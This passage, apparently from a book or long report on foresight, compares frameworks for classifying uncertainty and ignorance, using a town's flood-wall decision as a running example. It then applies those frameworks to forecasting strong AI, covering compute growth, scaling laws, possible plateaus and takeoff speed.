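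The British researcher Andy Stirling starts from such quarrels. Stirling (2010), in *Keep It Complex*, distinguishes four conditions, which he arranges in a grid according to whether people have a sound basis for probabilities and whether the outcomes themselves are clear:

| | Outcomes clear | Outcomes unclear or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound basis for probabilities** | Risk: damage from ordinary floods, estimated from long records | Ambiguity: a wall that will certainly dry out a wetland, which some residents count as a serious loss and others do not |
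| **No sound basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty: damage from a rise in sea level that nobody can put odds on | Ignorance: effects on the river that nobody has thought of |

Stirling's "ambiguity" can exist even when everyone agrees about what will happen. *Risky Advice*, a newspaper column in The New Dawn, presents his scheme with the examples of nuclear power, genetically modified food and the Iraq War. All three were definitely happening, but people disagreed about whether they left the world better or worse, and compared with what. The original scale of Walker and colleagues does not cover this kind of disagreement. Even the later versions, which add weights, depend on an agreed list of outcomes, whereas Stirling's ambiguity includes disputes over what belongs on the list. For example, one resident may see the wall as a way to prevent damage, and another may see it as the town's decision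 to send its water to the village downstream.

Better science may not resolve such a dispute. Suppose a third of the residents prefer the wall to restoring the marsh, and the marsh to moving the houses. Another third prefer the marsh, then moving, then the wall, and the remaining third prefer moving, then the wall, then the marsh. Two-thirds then favour the wall over the marsh, two-thirds favour the marsh over moving, and two-thirds favour moving over the wall. Whichever option is chosen, two-thirds of the residents would prefer another, although nobody is confused about the facts. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a general theorem about such problems, and Stirling relies on work of this kind to argue that analysis under ambiguity is not guaranteed to produce a single answer.

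He supports the argument with 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many of them gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none. Taken together, their results differed by many orders of magnitude, and the ranges overlapped so much that they could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. This is strong evidence that individual studies were overconfident, but weaker evidence for ambiguity, since some of the spread could come from ordinary errors and different data.

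The grid is much coarser than the scales. It does not distinguish a ranking by likelihood from a complete absence of odds, identify where in a model the uncertainty lies, or show whether more research would help. Writers also use the word "ambiguity" differently. For Stirling, it means disagreement about outcomes, while for Courtney it means an environment too unpredictable to bound. *Aging and wisdom*, an article on how decision-making changes with age, explains that decision theorists call a choice ambiguous when nobody knows the objective probabilities. This is close to what Stirling calls uncertainty.

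### Uncertainty as one kind of ignorance

All these schemes treat ignorance as the most extreme form of uncertainty. In 1989, the psychologist Michael Smithson instead made uncertainty one small branch of ignorance. *Ignorance*, his short account of that taxonomy, first divides ignorance into error, which is a state a person is in, and irrelevance, which covers the things people ignore.

Error, in his sense, includes distorted beliefs, as when the town's map shows a street 30 centimetres higher than it is, and incomplete ones. Incompleteness is either an absence of information or uncertainty, which can take the form of probability, vagueness ("30 to 40 minutes") or ambiguity, where a statement has several distinct senses. Irrelevance covers matters that people think they do not need to know about, matters that nobody could decide even in principle, and taboos. A council is ignorant through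 taboo if it never asks whether to abandon the riverside because the question alone would ruin house prices there.

A scale of uncertainty does not detect the wrong map or the forbidden question. Engineers with a wrong map may be confident and place themselves near the certain end. Norton and colleagues make the same objection to the 2003 scale, arguing that certainty does not make a judgement correct and that unrecognised ignorance is not a low degree of confidence. Kohler adds the related "unknown known", which he defines for foresight as knowledge that exists in the wider community but has not reached decision-makers. For example, if an insurer's archive describes a flood higher than any in the engineers' records, the engineers can find this out by asking around, without new research.

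Smithson later added a type he calls conflictive uncertainty, which arises when sources contradict each other. He and other researchers found that people often regard it as worse than other unknowns, especially when the sources are experts. This may help explain why disagreement is so prominent in definitions of deep uncertainty.

### Can a rational person always state a probability?

Most of these classifications assume that someone can list the outcomes and still have no probabilities for them. Bayesians deny this, because they treat a probability as a person's degree of belief and hold that a rational person always has one, however poor the evidence. On this view, deep uncertainty is ordinary uncertainty based on weak evidence.

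They argue that since the council cannot avoid choosing, it might as well state its probability and check it for consistency. Suppose the wall costs €20 million and would prevent a loss of €200 million in a severe flood. By the standard of expected loss, building makes sense if *p* × 200 is greater than 20, where *p* is the probability of such a flood, so *p* must be above 10%. A council that builds is acting as if *p* were above 10%, and one that refuses or delays is acting as if it were below.

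Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, working separately between the world wars, showed why consistency matters. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth €1 if the town floods, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth €1 if it does not, has spent €1.20 to receive €1 whatever happens. Betting rates that obey the laws of probability never lead to a certain loss of this kind. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved, more generally, that a person whose preferences satisfy a set of reasonable-looking axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single set of subjective probabilities.

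On this view, rival models are not an obstacle. If one model gives a 5% chance of a severe flood and another gives 30%, a council that trusts them equally can average them to 17.5% and build. Marchau and colleagues report that some people also defend attaching probabilities to climate scenarios on practical grounds, arguing that if the experts decline to do so, everyone else will supply their own, less informed numbers.

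In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, challenged Savage's axioms with a thought experiment. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in an unknown mixture. People first choose between winning a prize if a ball drawn at random is red and winning if it is black. They then choose between winning if it is red or yellow and winning if it is black or yellow. Many choose red in the first case and black-or-yellow in the second, because they know the number of winning balls in each (30 and 60). No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black means *p*(red) > *p*(black), but preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow means *p*(black) + *p*(yellow) > *p*(red) + *p*(yellow), and so *p*(black) > *p*(red).

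A Bayesian can call these choices a mistake, but people usually correct a mistake once someone explains it, and Ellsberg reported that several experts, including Savage, stood by their choices after reflection. Howard Raiffa, another Bayesian, gave a better answer. He compared two plans. The first is to toss a coin and take one of the two popular bets on heads and the other on tails. The second does the same with the two unpopular bets. Whichever ball is drawn, each plan wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both have a 50% chance. It seems odd to prefer both parts of one plan when the whole is no better than its rival. One can reply that the preference disappears because the coin cancels out the unknown mixture, and that the town cannot cancel out what it does not know about the sea in this way.

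Ellsberg's choices make sense if a person may hold a range of probabilities. In the urn, the probability of red is exactly 1/3 and that of black lies somewhere between 0 and 2/3. One well-known rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on an axiomatic footing in 1989, scores each action *a* by its worst expected utility over the set *C* of probability distributions that the person considers possible:

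V(*a*) = min over *p* in *C* of Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*o*(*a*, *s*))

If the prize is worth 1, the bet on red scores 1/3 and the bet on black scores 0. The bet on black or yellow scores 2/3, and the bet on red or yellow scores 1/3. In each pair, the popular choice is the bet with the higher score.

Imprecise probabilities also weaken the argument from betting. A person who will buy the flood ticket for no more than 5 cents and sell it for no less than 30 cents has no single betting rate, yet nobody can trap that person into a certain loss. The decision to build doesn't reveal a belief that *p* is above 10% either, because a council whose range runs from 5% to 30% might build purely out of caution. However, the approach has drawbacks. The worst-case rule considers only the most pessimistic distribution, and someone still has to choose exact numbers for the ends of the range. Norton and colleagues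 mention other methods between full probabilities and none, including simple bounds on what is possible and "fuzzy sets", which grade outcomes from possible to impossible, and criticise the 2003 scale for omitting them.

Outcomes that nobody has listed are a greater difficulty for the Bayesian, because expected utility is a sum over every possible state of the world. One can add an entry for "something else" and give it 5%, but one cannot say how good or bad it would be. Revising a belief by Bayes' theorem also requires knowing how probable the new evidence would be under each hypothesis, and "something else" does not make any evidence probable or improbable. Stirling gives the example of halogenated hydrocarbons, chemicals that seemed inert and harmless until scientists belatedly recognised that they were damaging the ozone layer. Reserving 5% for surprises would not have given a regulator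 a better idea of where to look.

A probability, like a forecast of AGI, needs a clearly described event. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, treats the uncertainty of an ill-defined question as impossible to quantify. For a well-defined question, it states only that particular assessors may be unable to quantify some source of uncertainty with the evidence they have at the time. A Bayesian could accept the first point but dispute the second.

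For a well-described flood, then, the Bayesian is largely right that the council can produce a number, and it may decide better with one. *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016) objects chiefly to presenting such a number as a sufficient account of everything in dispute. Much of the difficulty comes before the calculation, when someone has to decide which options, states and outcomes to include. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) argues that methods for deep uncertainty go beyond standard decision theory mainly in the attention they give to these choices, and that decision theorists could learn from that work and contribute to it.

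## How do levels of knowledge match kinds of future?

Scales of uncertainty grade problems by how much anyone can say about them. Some foresight researchers have also tried to match each grade with a kind of future and a level of knowledge. If the matches held, planners who knew what kind of future they were studying could look up how much they could hope to know about it and which methods to use. Magruk made a detailed attempt at this in 2020, drawing largely on older schemes. Understanding those schemes makes it easier to see the strengths and faults of his.

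### What people know about their own knowledge

One of these schemes classifies knowledge by whether a person has it and whether they are aware of having or lacking it. Donald Rumsfeld, then the American defence secretary, made three of the four possible combinations famous in 2002, and other writers added the fourth, the unknown known.

| | Aware | Unaware |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the knowledge** | Known known (conscious knowledge) | Unknown known (tacit knowledge) |
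| **Lacks the knowledge** | Known unknown (conscious ignorance) | Unknown unknown (meta-ignorance) |

In the town on the tidal river, the height of last year's flood is a known known and the height of next year's is a known unknown. A lock-keeper who can tell from the look of the water that a flood is coming, but cannot explain how, has tacit knowledge. The effect of pumping groundwater was an unknown unknown until somebody noticed the land sinking.

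In *Analysis of Uncertainties and Levels of Foreknowledge in Relation to Major Features*, Magruk adds a fifth state, error, in which people think they know something but do not. An example comes from an article in Farsight, a magazine of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies. In 1830 the Swedish navy planted more than 300,000 oaks on the island of Visingsö to provide timber for warships. The trees were ready in the 1970s, long after shipbuilders had changed to iron and steel. The planners evidently believed, wrongly, that warships would still be made of wood. Unlike meta-ignorance, error involves a belief that critics can challenge. Magruk had conflated the two in 2020, when he described people who do not know that they do not know as mistakenly believing that they know enough.

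Futures researchers use the term "unknown known" in different ways. Magruk uses it for tacit knowledge, and Kohler for knowledge that has not reached decision-makers. Others apply it to things that people wrongly think they understand, which Magruk would call errors.

A subject's place in the grid also depends on what a particular person knows at a particular time. In the early 1980s Herman Kahn, the RAND analyst who popularised scenarios, correctly anticipated that free-market capitalism would flourish for the rest of the century, but he did not foresee the rise of global jihadism, the growing risk of pandemics or the threat from climate change. Farsight's writer distinguishes between these failures. Rachel Carson's bestseller *Silent Spring* had warned about pollution in 1962, so Kahn could at least have known that he had an unanswered question about the environment. The idea that shrinking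 habitats would bring people into closer contact with animal viruses was apparently not under discussion, so he had much less chance of noticing that gap in his knowledge.

### The futures cone

The futures cone sorts people's ideas about what may happen. Its point is the present, and it widens with time as the range of conceivable futures grows. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, traces its classes to a 1978 article by Norman Henchey, who distinguished possible, plausible, probable and preferable futures. Charles Taylor of the US Army War College wrote of a "cone of plausibility" in 1990, and Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold drew Henchey's classes as a cone in 1994. Voros began using the diagram as a foresight analyst in 2000 and gradually added to it. His version has seven classes:

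- **Potential** futures are all those that lie ahead, including the ones nobody can imagine.
- **Preposterous** futures are those that people dismiss as ridiculous or impossible.
- **Possible** futures might happen, but only with knowledge that nobody has yet. Voros's example is the warp drive of science fiction.
- **Plausible** futures could happen, given what people now understand about nature and society.
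- **Probable** futures are likely, usually because present trends lead towards them.
- The **projected** future is the single one in which the past simply continues.
- **Preferable** futures are those that somebody thinks ought to happen.

He once included an eighth class, the predicted future, for what someone claims will happen. He dropped it because it tended to close people's minds to the other classes, which defeats the purpose of the diagram.

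Voros describes the classes as nested, so that every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible one is also possible:

projected ⊂ probable ⊂ plausible ⊂ possible ⊂ potential

Preposterous futures are better understood as a ring outside the possible than as part of this chain, because nobody considers the same future both likely and ridiculous. Preferable futures can belong to any of the other classes, since people can want anything from business as usual to something outlandish. Wild cards, which are improbable events with very large effects, can come from anywhere outside the probable.

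All these labels record present judgements, which change over time and can differ between people. The Moon landing of 1969 passed through most of the classes, from preposterous to projected, before it became history. The cone is therefore a poor instrument for measuring the future, but Voros mainly uses it to choose questions for a workshop. He recommends starting with the projected future and moving outwards. Participants who have just discussed what they expect in the next twelve months can then consider which "impossible" things might happen. With the new question, they can say things they would otherwise keep to themselves.

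### Magruk's eight rows

Magruk restored the predicted future to the cone, added a "pictured" future, and gave every class of future except the preferable one a scope of uncertainty and a level of knowledge. He illustrated them with technologies connected to Industry 4.0, the use of networked digital systems throughout manufacturing.

| Scope of uncertainty | Kind of future | Level of knowledge | Magruk's example |
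|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Predicted | Nomological (based on laws) | Cryptocurrencies |
| Surface | Projected | Plain | Delivery by autonomous vehicles |
| Statistical | Probable | Based on current trends | Avatar companions, such as chatbots |
| Scenario | Plausible | Based on current knowledge | Four-dimensional materials |
| Outspread | Pictured | Borrowed | Swarm robotics |
| Substantial | Possible | Blurry | Transhuman technologies |
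| Deep | Preposterous | Irrational | Artificial consciousness |
| Absolute | Potential | Total ignorance | None (a question mark) |

At zero uncertainty, fundamental laws determine what will happen, and people can be almost 100% sure of it. Magruk considers this very rare. His example, cryptocurrencies, is a strange choice because no law guarantees their future. In support, he cites Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, who called bitcoin's blockchain the heart of Industry 4.0, but this is only Schwab's opinion of how important cryptocurrencies are.

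Surface uncertainty accompanies simple extrapolation from past data. People are aware of what they know and what they don't, and they can learn more through research or by listening to others. The statistical and scenario rows correspond to the levels of the same names on Walker's scale. Magruk puts four-dimensional materials, which are printed objects designed to change their shape or properties over time, in the scenario row. These materials were at an early stage of development in 2020.

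The pictured future is one that people take from somebody else, perhaps from advertising, a company's vision of its products, a science fiction film, or a project that succeeded elsewhere. They assume, rather naively, that things will turn out the same way for them. A council might order a flood barrier, for instance, because another city's barrier works well. Magruk's example is swarm robotics, in which many simple machines coordinate as ants or bees do. He mentions the shape-changing machine from the *Terminator* films as one of the images attached to it.

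Under substantial uncertainty, people cannot tell even the general direction of change, but they realise that they do not know. Magruk applies this level to technologies that would join people to machines, for instance by connecting brains to databases. Under deep uncertainty, people wrongly believe that they know enough, and their habits of thought keep them from considering what they have missed. Magruk places artificial consciousness at this level and describes it as a high-level science fiction idea. Absolute uncertainty concerns what nobody can imagine, so he could not give an example.

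The matrix is meant to help people choose foresight methods. Magruk draws his suggestions from his own catalogue of 116 methods. He suggests literature reviews and expert panels for the predicted future, and counts of scientific publications for the projected one. He recommends wild cards and weak signals (early, ambiguous signs of change) for possible futures, and speculative writing, alternative history and the analysis of science fiction for preposterous ones.

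### The three tomorrows

Several of Magruk's rows draw on *The Three Tomorrows of Postnormal Times* (Sardar and Sweeney, 2016), which uses "postnormal" for a period in which complexity, chaos and contradictions make established ways of planning unreliable. To study such a period, it divides the future into three overlapping tomorrows, each with its own kind of uncertainty, its own kind of ignorance and an animal that represents its surprises.

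Sardar and Sweeney's "extended present" covers roughly the next five to ten years, in which trends already under way will work themselves out. In 2014 the editor of a gadget magazine boasted of having predicted Apple's "iWatch" almost four years earlier. Sardar and Sweeney give this prediction little credit, because the trend towards wearable computers was well established by 2008. The editor also got the name wrong, since another company had registered it and Apple had to call its product something else. The extended present involves surface uncertainty, in which people know the direction of change but cannot estimate its size or probability. The matching form of ignorance, "plain ignorance", can be overcome by study and by asking the right questions. The animal that represents this kind of future is the black elephant, Vinay Gupta's term for an event that experts widely predict, that others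 ignore, and that everyone then treats as a surprise. Climate change is the obvious case, as scientists had described the problem of carbon dioxide in a report to President Johnson in 1965.

The familiar futures lie ten to twenty years ahead. They seem familiar because films, advertisements and corporate visions have already shown them to us. There are many alternatives, and people can say little about which way things will go, which Sardar and Sweeney call shallow uncertainty. The matching kind of ignorance is "vincible", a term they borrow from Catholic ethics and redefine as ignorance that no amount of study can remove now, but that time may. For example, they think people will learn how genetically modified food affects the food chain only after at least a generation has lived with it. The surprises in these futures are black swans, Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events, some of them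 beneficial, that even experts do not see coming.

The unthought futures lie more than twenty years ahead. People could think about them but overlook them because of their assumptions. The uncertainty is deep and the ignorance "invincible", meaning that people cannot overcome it with their usual tools and have to question those assumptions. Black jellyfish are small, ordinary things that grow out of control through feedback. Sardar and Sweeney chose the name because warmer and more acidic seas favour huge blooms of jellyfish. These blooms have forced coastal power stations to shut down, including nuclear ones, a risk that few people concerned with reactor safety would have considered.

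Their definition of "deep uncertainty" is narrower than Lempert and colleagues' definition because it requires that people's whole way of understanding a system has failed. Disagreement about the odds among experts who understand one another would count as deep uncertainty only under the older definition.

### Do knowledge, uncertainty and time move together?

Magruk assumes that people know less and face more uncertainty the further ahead they look. This is a fair rule of thumb for technology and politics, but it has exceptions. According to Farsight, predictions of the Earth's climate in 80 million years seem more solid than predictions for five million years from now. Geologists can work out roughly where the continents will be in 80 million years, and they expect the planet to be extremely hot and humid. The climate in five million years depends on whether human emissions interrupt a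 long cooling trend, and nobody can be sure whether they will.

The flood wall example shows the same thing. With a 39% chance of a four-metre flood in fifty years, the council can hardly say whether there will be one. At the same yearly rate of one in a hundred, the chance over 500 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The council can be nearly certain of a flood in the longer period, but it can't name the year. This calculation assumes a constant climate, which is unrealistic over five centuries. That suggests why distant futures are usually harder to predict, since the conditions behind a calculation have more time to change. Distance matters much less where those conditions are very stable, as with the drift of continents.

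Sardar and Sweeney are more cautious than Magruk about time. They say that the three tomorrows exist side by side, and that something unthought can turn up in the extended present. If so, the ranges of years add little to the scheme, and it is unclear why black swans should belong to the middle tomorrow, since a bank, for example, can collapse without warning next week.

Uncertainty does not always fall as knowledge rises, either. Magruk accepts the distinction between epistemic and ontological uncertainty, yet he gives each row a single level of knowledge, which cannot express both. A fair coin toss, for example, combines full knowledge with uncertainty. His absolute row combines total ignorance with an inherent variability that no research can reduce, but the two can occur separately. The townspeople were totally ignorant of the effect of pumping groundwater, though a geologist could have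 explained it to them in one conversation. The Swedish planners do not fit the scheme either, because they felt little uncertainty while knowing nothing about the warships of the 1970s.

Magruk's examples seem to confirm the link with time, but he chose them partly by the time horizons that researchers at Imperial College London had assigned them and partly by how much people knew about them. Examples chosen this way will show the link whether or not the general rule is true.

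### Can analysts tell the eight rows apart?

Magruk concedes that matching levels of knowledge to kinds of future is not always easy, and that the choice may be a matter of convenience. He finds only a slight difference between pictured and possible futures. A pictured future relies on somebody else's description, whereas people can come up with a possible one themselves. An idea could therefore move from possible to pictured when a planner learns that a novelist had already described it, even though its prospects have not changed. Magruk also classifies transhuman technologies inconsistently, as a potential future in the text and a possible one in the table.

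The order of the rows is also questionable. Sardar and Sweeney defined surface uncertainty as uncertainty in which nobody can estimate probabilities. Magruk kept the term but placed it nearer to certainty than statistical uncertainty, in which people know all the probabilities. Under the original definition, these two rows should be swapped. Lower down, he spread shallow uncertainty over the outspread and substantial rows. He also paired the preposterous future with the unthought one, though people can only ridicule an idea that someone has already thought of.

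The placement of tacit knowledge also changes. In 2020 Magruk associated it with very low predictability. In 2021 he used six cases instead of eight and matched tacit knowledge with zero uncertainty, reasoning that an expert might disclose something hidden. A planner who consulted both tables would get opposite advice. Both placements may be defensible, since a lock-keeper's hunch may be very reliable and still be useless to anyone else until he can explain it.

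To test whether different people understand the rows in the same way, a researcher could ask several analysts to sort the same list of technologies independently, then count how often they agreed. Two people choosing among the eight rows at random would agree 12.5% of the time, so only a much higher rate would suggest a shared understanding. Magruk did not run such a test. He derived the matrix from published work by deduction, and matched methods to rows by examining their characteristics and drawing on his experience of foresight projects.

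That is a normal way to propose a classification, and Voros has no stronger evidence for the cone. A classification can be useful because it reminds people of things they would otherwise forget. The pictured row does this well, since many confident statements about the future probably come from films and brochures. Magruk's advice about methods needs more evidence, because it implies that some methods work better than others for a given kind of future. Researchers would have to compare projects that followed the advice with similar projects that did not. Until they do, the matrix is a reasonable list of prompts, but planners should not treat a row as a measurement.

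### Does foresight produce knowledge at all?

Magruk calls most of his rows kinds of knowledge, which some of his colleagues would dispute. Philosophers have traditionally held that people know something only if it is true, they believe it, and they have good grounds for believing it. Nobody can yet check whether a statement about 2060 is true. *What can we know about the future?* (2022) applies criteria of this kind and describes the products of futures studies as representations of the future. Their value then depends largely on how credible they are, and the article recommends Stephen Toulmin's model of argument for improving them. In that model, a writer states a claim, the evidence for it, why the evidence supports it, and the circumstances in which the claim would fail.

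Olaf Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher gave a bolder answer in 1958. They argued that a field deserves to be called a science if it makes correct predictions in a systematic and reasoned way, even if the predictions are imprecise. They also thought that predictions may rest on much weaker evidence than explanations, because people have to act on small differences in probability. This defence still requires the predictions to be correct, and the record of the 1964 Delphi panel, which Helmer helped to run, is not encouraging.

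In *Foresight and Social Epistemology*, Shala (2018) gives up the requirement. She relies on the German philosopher Armin Grunwald, who found four ingredients in statements about the future. One is present knowledge, such as how much steel goes into a car. The others are estimates of how things will develop, assumptions that certain things will stay the same, and assumptions made for convenience, for example that there will be no world war. The Swedish navy's mistake was to assume that things would stay the same. Only present knowledge can be established as true, so Shala concludes that foresight should aim for coherent, well-argued accounts of the future.

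Coherence is harder to achieve than it sounds, particularly for a group. Shala uses a result by the political theorists Christian List and Philip Pettit, which three engineers in the river town can illustrate:

| | The sea will rise 80 cm | If it does, the wall will fail | The wall will fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Engineer B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Engineer C** | No | Yes | No |
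| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each engineer's opinions are consistent, but the majority opinions contradict each other. List and Pettit proved that any procedure can produce such contradictions if it accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, gives everyone equal weight, and decides each statement only from the votes on that statement. A panel can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises, with oceanographers judging the sea and engineers judging the wall, and then deducing the conclusion. However, the panel may then announce a conclusion that most of its members reject. In this example, it would announce that the wall will fail.

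Even a coherent account may be a fantasy, so Shala needs a further test. She takes it from the philosopher Helen Longino, who argued that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, which often contain values. Individual scientists may not notice their own assumptions, so Longino held that a science is objective to the degree that its members criticise one another effectively. Her four conditions for effective criticism are recognised places for it, shared standards, a community that changes its beliefs in response, and equality of intellectual authority, so that arguments count for more than power.

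Shala finds that foresight meets none of these conditions completely. It has places for criticism, including more than a dozen journals and two international associations, but some of these focus on forecasting or on futures in general, and the associations have a broad membership. The community has responded to criticism, most obviously when it stopped trying to predict one future and began to explore several. It does fairly well on equality, since many projects include people from different disciplines and members of the public, though lobbyists or a few forceful speakers can still dominate a workshop. Its main weakness is the lack of shared standards. Practitioners bring ideas of validity from their original disciplines, and proposals for common quality criteria are recent and compete with one another. *Theory of and within foresight* supports part of this diagnosis. It describes the links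 between mainstream foresight and theory as relatively weak, based on experience of reviewing for journals and conferences.

Clients create a further difficulty because, in foresight, they usually set the question and often take part in the work. Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, Shala allows values to guide the choice of question and to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not to replace evidence. But a ministry that has already promised to build a wall may commission a study in which every scenario requires one. Applying Longino's conditions would expose this only if outsiders could examine the study.

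*From Prediction to Wisdom* (Badiei Khamsefard and Afzali, 2025), a literature review, concludes that the validity of knowledge about the future depends on the researcher's paradigm, so shared standards may be unrealistic. Some researchers judge such knowledge by whether it corresponds to the facts, others by whether the story is coherent or inspires people. This may describe the field accurately, but it is much too permissive as a standard. If an inspiring story is valid by its own paradigm, calling it false is no objection, which doesn't help the council decide about the wall.

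Virmajoki (2026), in *The shining*, prefers to leave open whether futures studies is a science. He recommends examining how its researchers actually justify their claims, what their methods are for and what they assume about causes and possibilities, and he is impatient with debates about the nature of time. This is sensible, because "foresight" covers very different products. Shala thinks it would be wrong to judge foresight by the accuracy and repeatability expected of experiments. That is fair for scenarios not offered as predictions, but many foresight studies also contain dated forecasts. Good criticism within a community cannot replace checking these forecasts when the date arrives, and Longino herself acknowledged that such criticism may miss an assumption that everyone shares.

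## Where does strong AI fall on these scales?

Strong AI raises questions that fall at different levels. For example, there are good records of how fast developers are adding computing power, but there is no accepted theory for judging whether a machine could be conscious. Planners who assign one level to the whole prospect will be overconfident about some parts and give up too early on others.

### Two entries in Magruk's table

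Magruk came close to placing strong AI in *Analysis of Uncertainties and Levels of Foreknowledge in Relation to Major Features*, although his main example there is quantum technology. He takes six ideas that different foresight methods might turn up and gives each a level of knowledge, a scope of uncertainty and a kind of future. Two of them concern AI or the mind:

| | An artificial-life approach to AGI | The Orch-OR theory of consciousness |
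|---|---|---|
| **Foresight method** | Weak signals | Genius forecasting (one gifted person's judgement) |
| **Level of knowledge** | Meta-ignorance | Error |
| **Scope of uncertainty** | Substantial | Deep |
| **Kind of future** | Possible | Preposterous |

Researchers who take the artificial-life approach create artificial organisms and try to imitate the open-ended way ecosystems develop. Orch-OR, a theory by Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, attributes consciousness to quantum effects. Magruk thinks the theory rests on sparse evidence and goes beyond what is scientifically credible.

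In his 2020 matrix, he had also used artificial consciousness as his example of a preposterous future. Together, the two tables separate the two senses of strong AI, classing a machine with general abilities as a possible future and a machine with a mind as a preposterous one. Searle's argument is a good reason to separate them, since it implies that tests could confirm only the general abilities.

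However, neither 2021 entry is quite about strong AI. The AGI entry describes an unusual route to it that the leading companies are not taking. The other entry, Orch-OR, is a theory of how consciousness arises in people. Penrose holds that consciousness is not computation, so if he were right, no ordinary computer program would be conscious. Rejecting his theory therefore removes an argument against conscious machines and gives no reason to call them preposterous.

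The AGI entry also contradicts itself. Meta-ignorance means not knowing that one does not know, yet Magruk explains the entry by saying that "we are aware that we do not have enough knowledge". By his own definitions, this is conscious ignorance, the label he gives to the idea of a quantum internet. Both could be right if meta-ignorance describes people before they notice the weak signal and the explanation describes them afterwards, but Magruk does not say so. In any case, meta-ignorance is the wrong label for AGI in 2026, because thousands of researchers have answered surveys about what they do not know. The label can apply only to consequences of AGI that nobody has thought of yet.

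### Six questions instead of one

Assessing the parts of the prospect separately is more useful to planners, so the table below assigns each part a level on the 2003 scale. The second, third and fourth rows correspond to what Sarma and colleagues call cruxes, questions that lead experts to different timelines when they answer them differently. Other analysts could reasonably place some rows a level higher or lower.

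| Part of the question | Level in December 2026 | Main reason | Could research reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast computing inputs grow | Statistical for a few years, scenario after that | Long record, but growth depends on money, chips and electricity | Partly |
| Whether present methods are enough (capability) | Scenario | Clear alternatives that fit the same data | Yes, through larger training runs |
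| How fast AI speeds up AI research (takeoff) | A rough estimate for the present, scenario for the future | First measurements, from one company | Yes, if companies share their data |
| How fast the economy absorbs AI (diffusion) | Scenario | Disputed precedents and choices not yet made | Partly |
| What a system more capable than its makers would do | Recognised ignorance about its methods, scenario about the results | Nobody can list strategies they are unable to invent | Partly |
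| Whether it would be conscious | Recognised ignorance | No accepted theory or test | Unknown |

### Computing power

The computing used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Sarma and colleagues rate this trend among the most robust signals available, and over short periods it supports something like a statistical forecast. Two more years of this growth would multiply today's figure by 16 to 36, a range an electricity planner could use. After ten years the multiple would be anywhere from about one million to 60 million, a range much less useful for planning.

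The longer forecast also assumes that the causes of growth will continue. Much of the growth has come from companies increasing their spending, which they could stop doing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) lists other possible limits, including chip production, the expansion of electricity grids and a supply shock. Even a perfect forecast of computing power would not show what developers could do with it.

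### Are present methods enough?

Sarma and colleagues consider the capability crux arguably the central disagreement about AGI. The disagreement is over whether developers can build AGI by training current kinds of systems with more computing power and data, or whether they need a fundamentally new approach.

Those who think present methods are enough rely on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the resources used in training and a model's error. In a simple version, where *C* is the amount of computing and *b* is a constant:

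error ∝ *C*^(−*b*)

If *b* is 0.05, every doubling of computing reduces the error by about 3.4%. Researchers have found relationships of this form across several orders of magnitude. But the error measures how well a model predicts its data, and no comparable law connects it to general intelligence.

Abilities that seem to appear suddenly may have grown gradually. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will complete the whole task about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If its accuracy per step rises steadily to 95%, it will complete the task about 60% of the time. Someone who records only complete successes will see a leap. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported leaps result from this kind of measurement, which is reassuring for forecasters if they can find the gradual measure in advance.

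Critics doubt that the trend leads to general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of present methods, argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan. Others point out that between 2026 and 2032 developers may use up the high-quality public text written by people. In the strongest version of the objection, present systems fall short of AGI and also cannot invent the design that would replace them.

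In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that the most informative evidence would be how the next, much larger models handled unfamiliar problems. Results since then, including GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3 and the past year's gains on the Remote Labor Index, favour the optimists.

These results do not exclude a plateau. Anthropic thinks one is unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off, but it also says it is unclear whether today's methods can produce good research judgement. It accepts that its exponential curves may turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. The two are hard to tell apart early on. When a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential curve it started along. Measurement noise could easily obscure a difference of that size, so past growth is weak evidence about where the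 ceiling is, and the question belongs under scenario uncertainty despite the amount of data.

### How fast is AI speeding up AI research?

The takeoff crux is how fast AI's abilities would grow after it reaches the human level at key tasks, and whether outsiders would notice in time to respond. Writers disagree about what "slow" means. For the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so Christiano's slow takeoff would still be extremely fast by historical standards.

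Sarma and colleagues distinguish three positions. Some people expect a gradual takeoff, in which AI speeds up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible products at each stage. Others expect a rapid takeoff, in which each system helps to build a better one, so that years of progress take months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory before the public sees anything. A third group thinks that shortages of hardware, data or new ideas would hold progress back for a decade or more, even after AI had taken over all the research.

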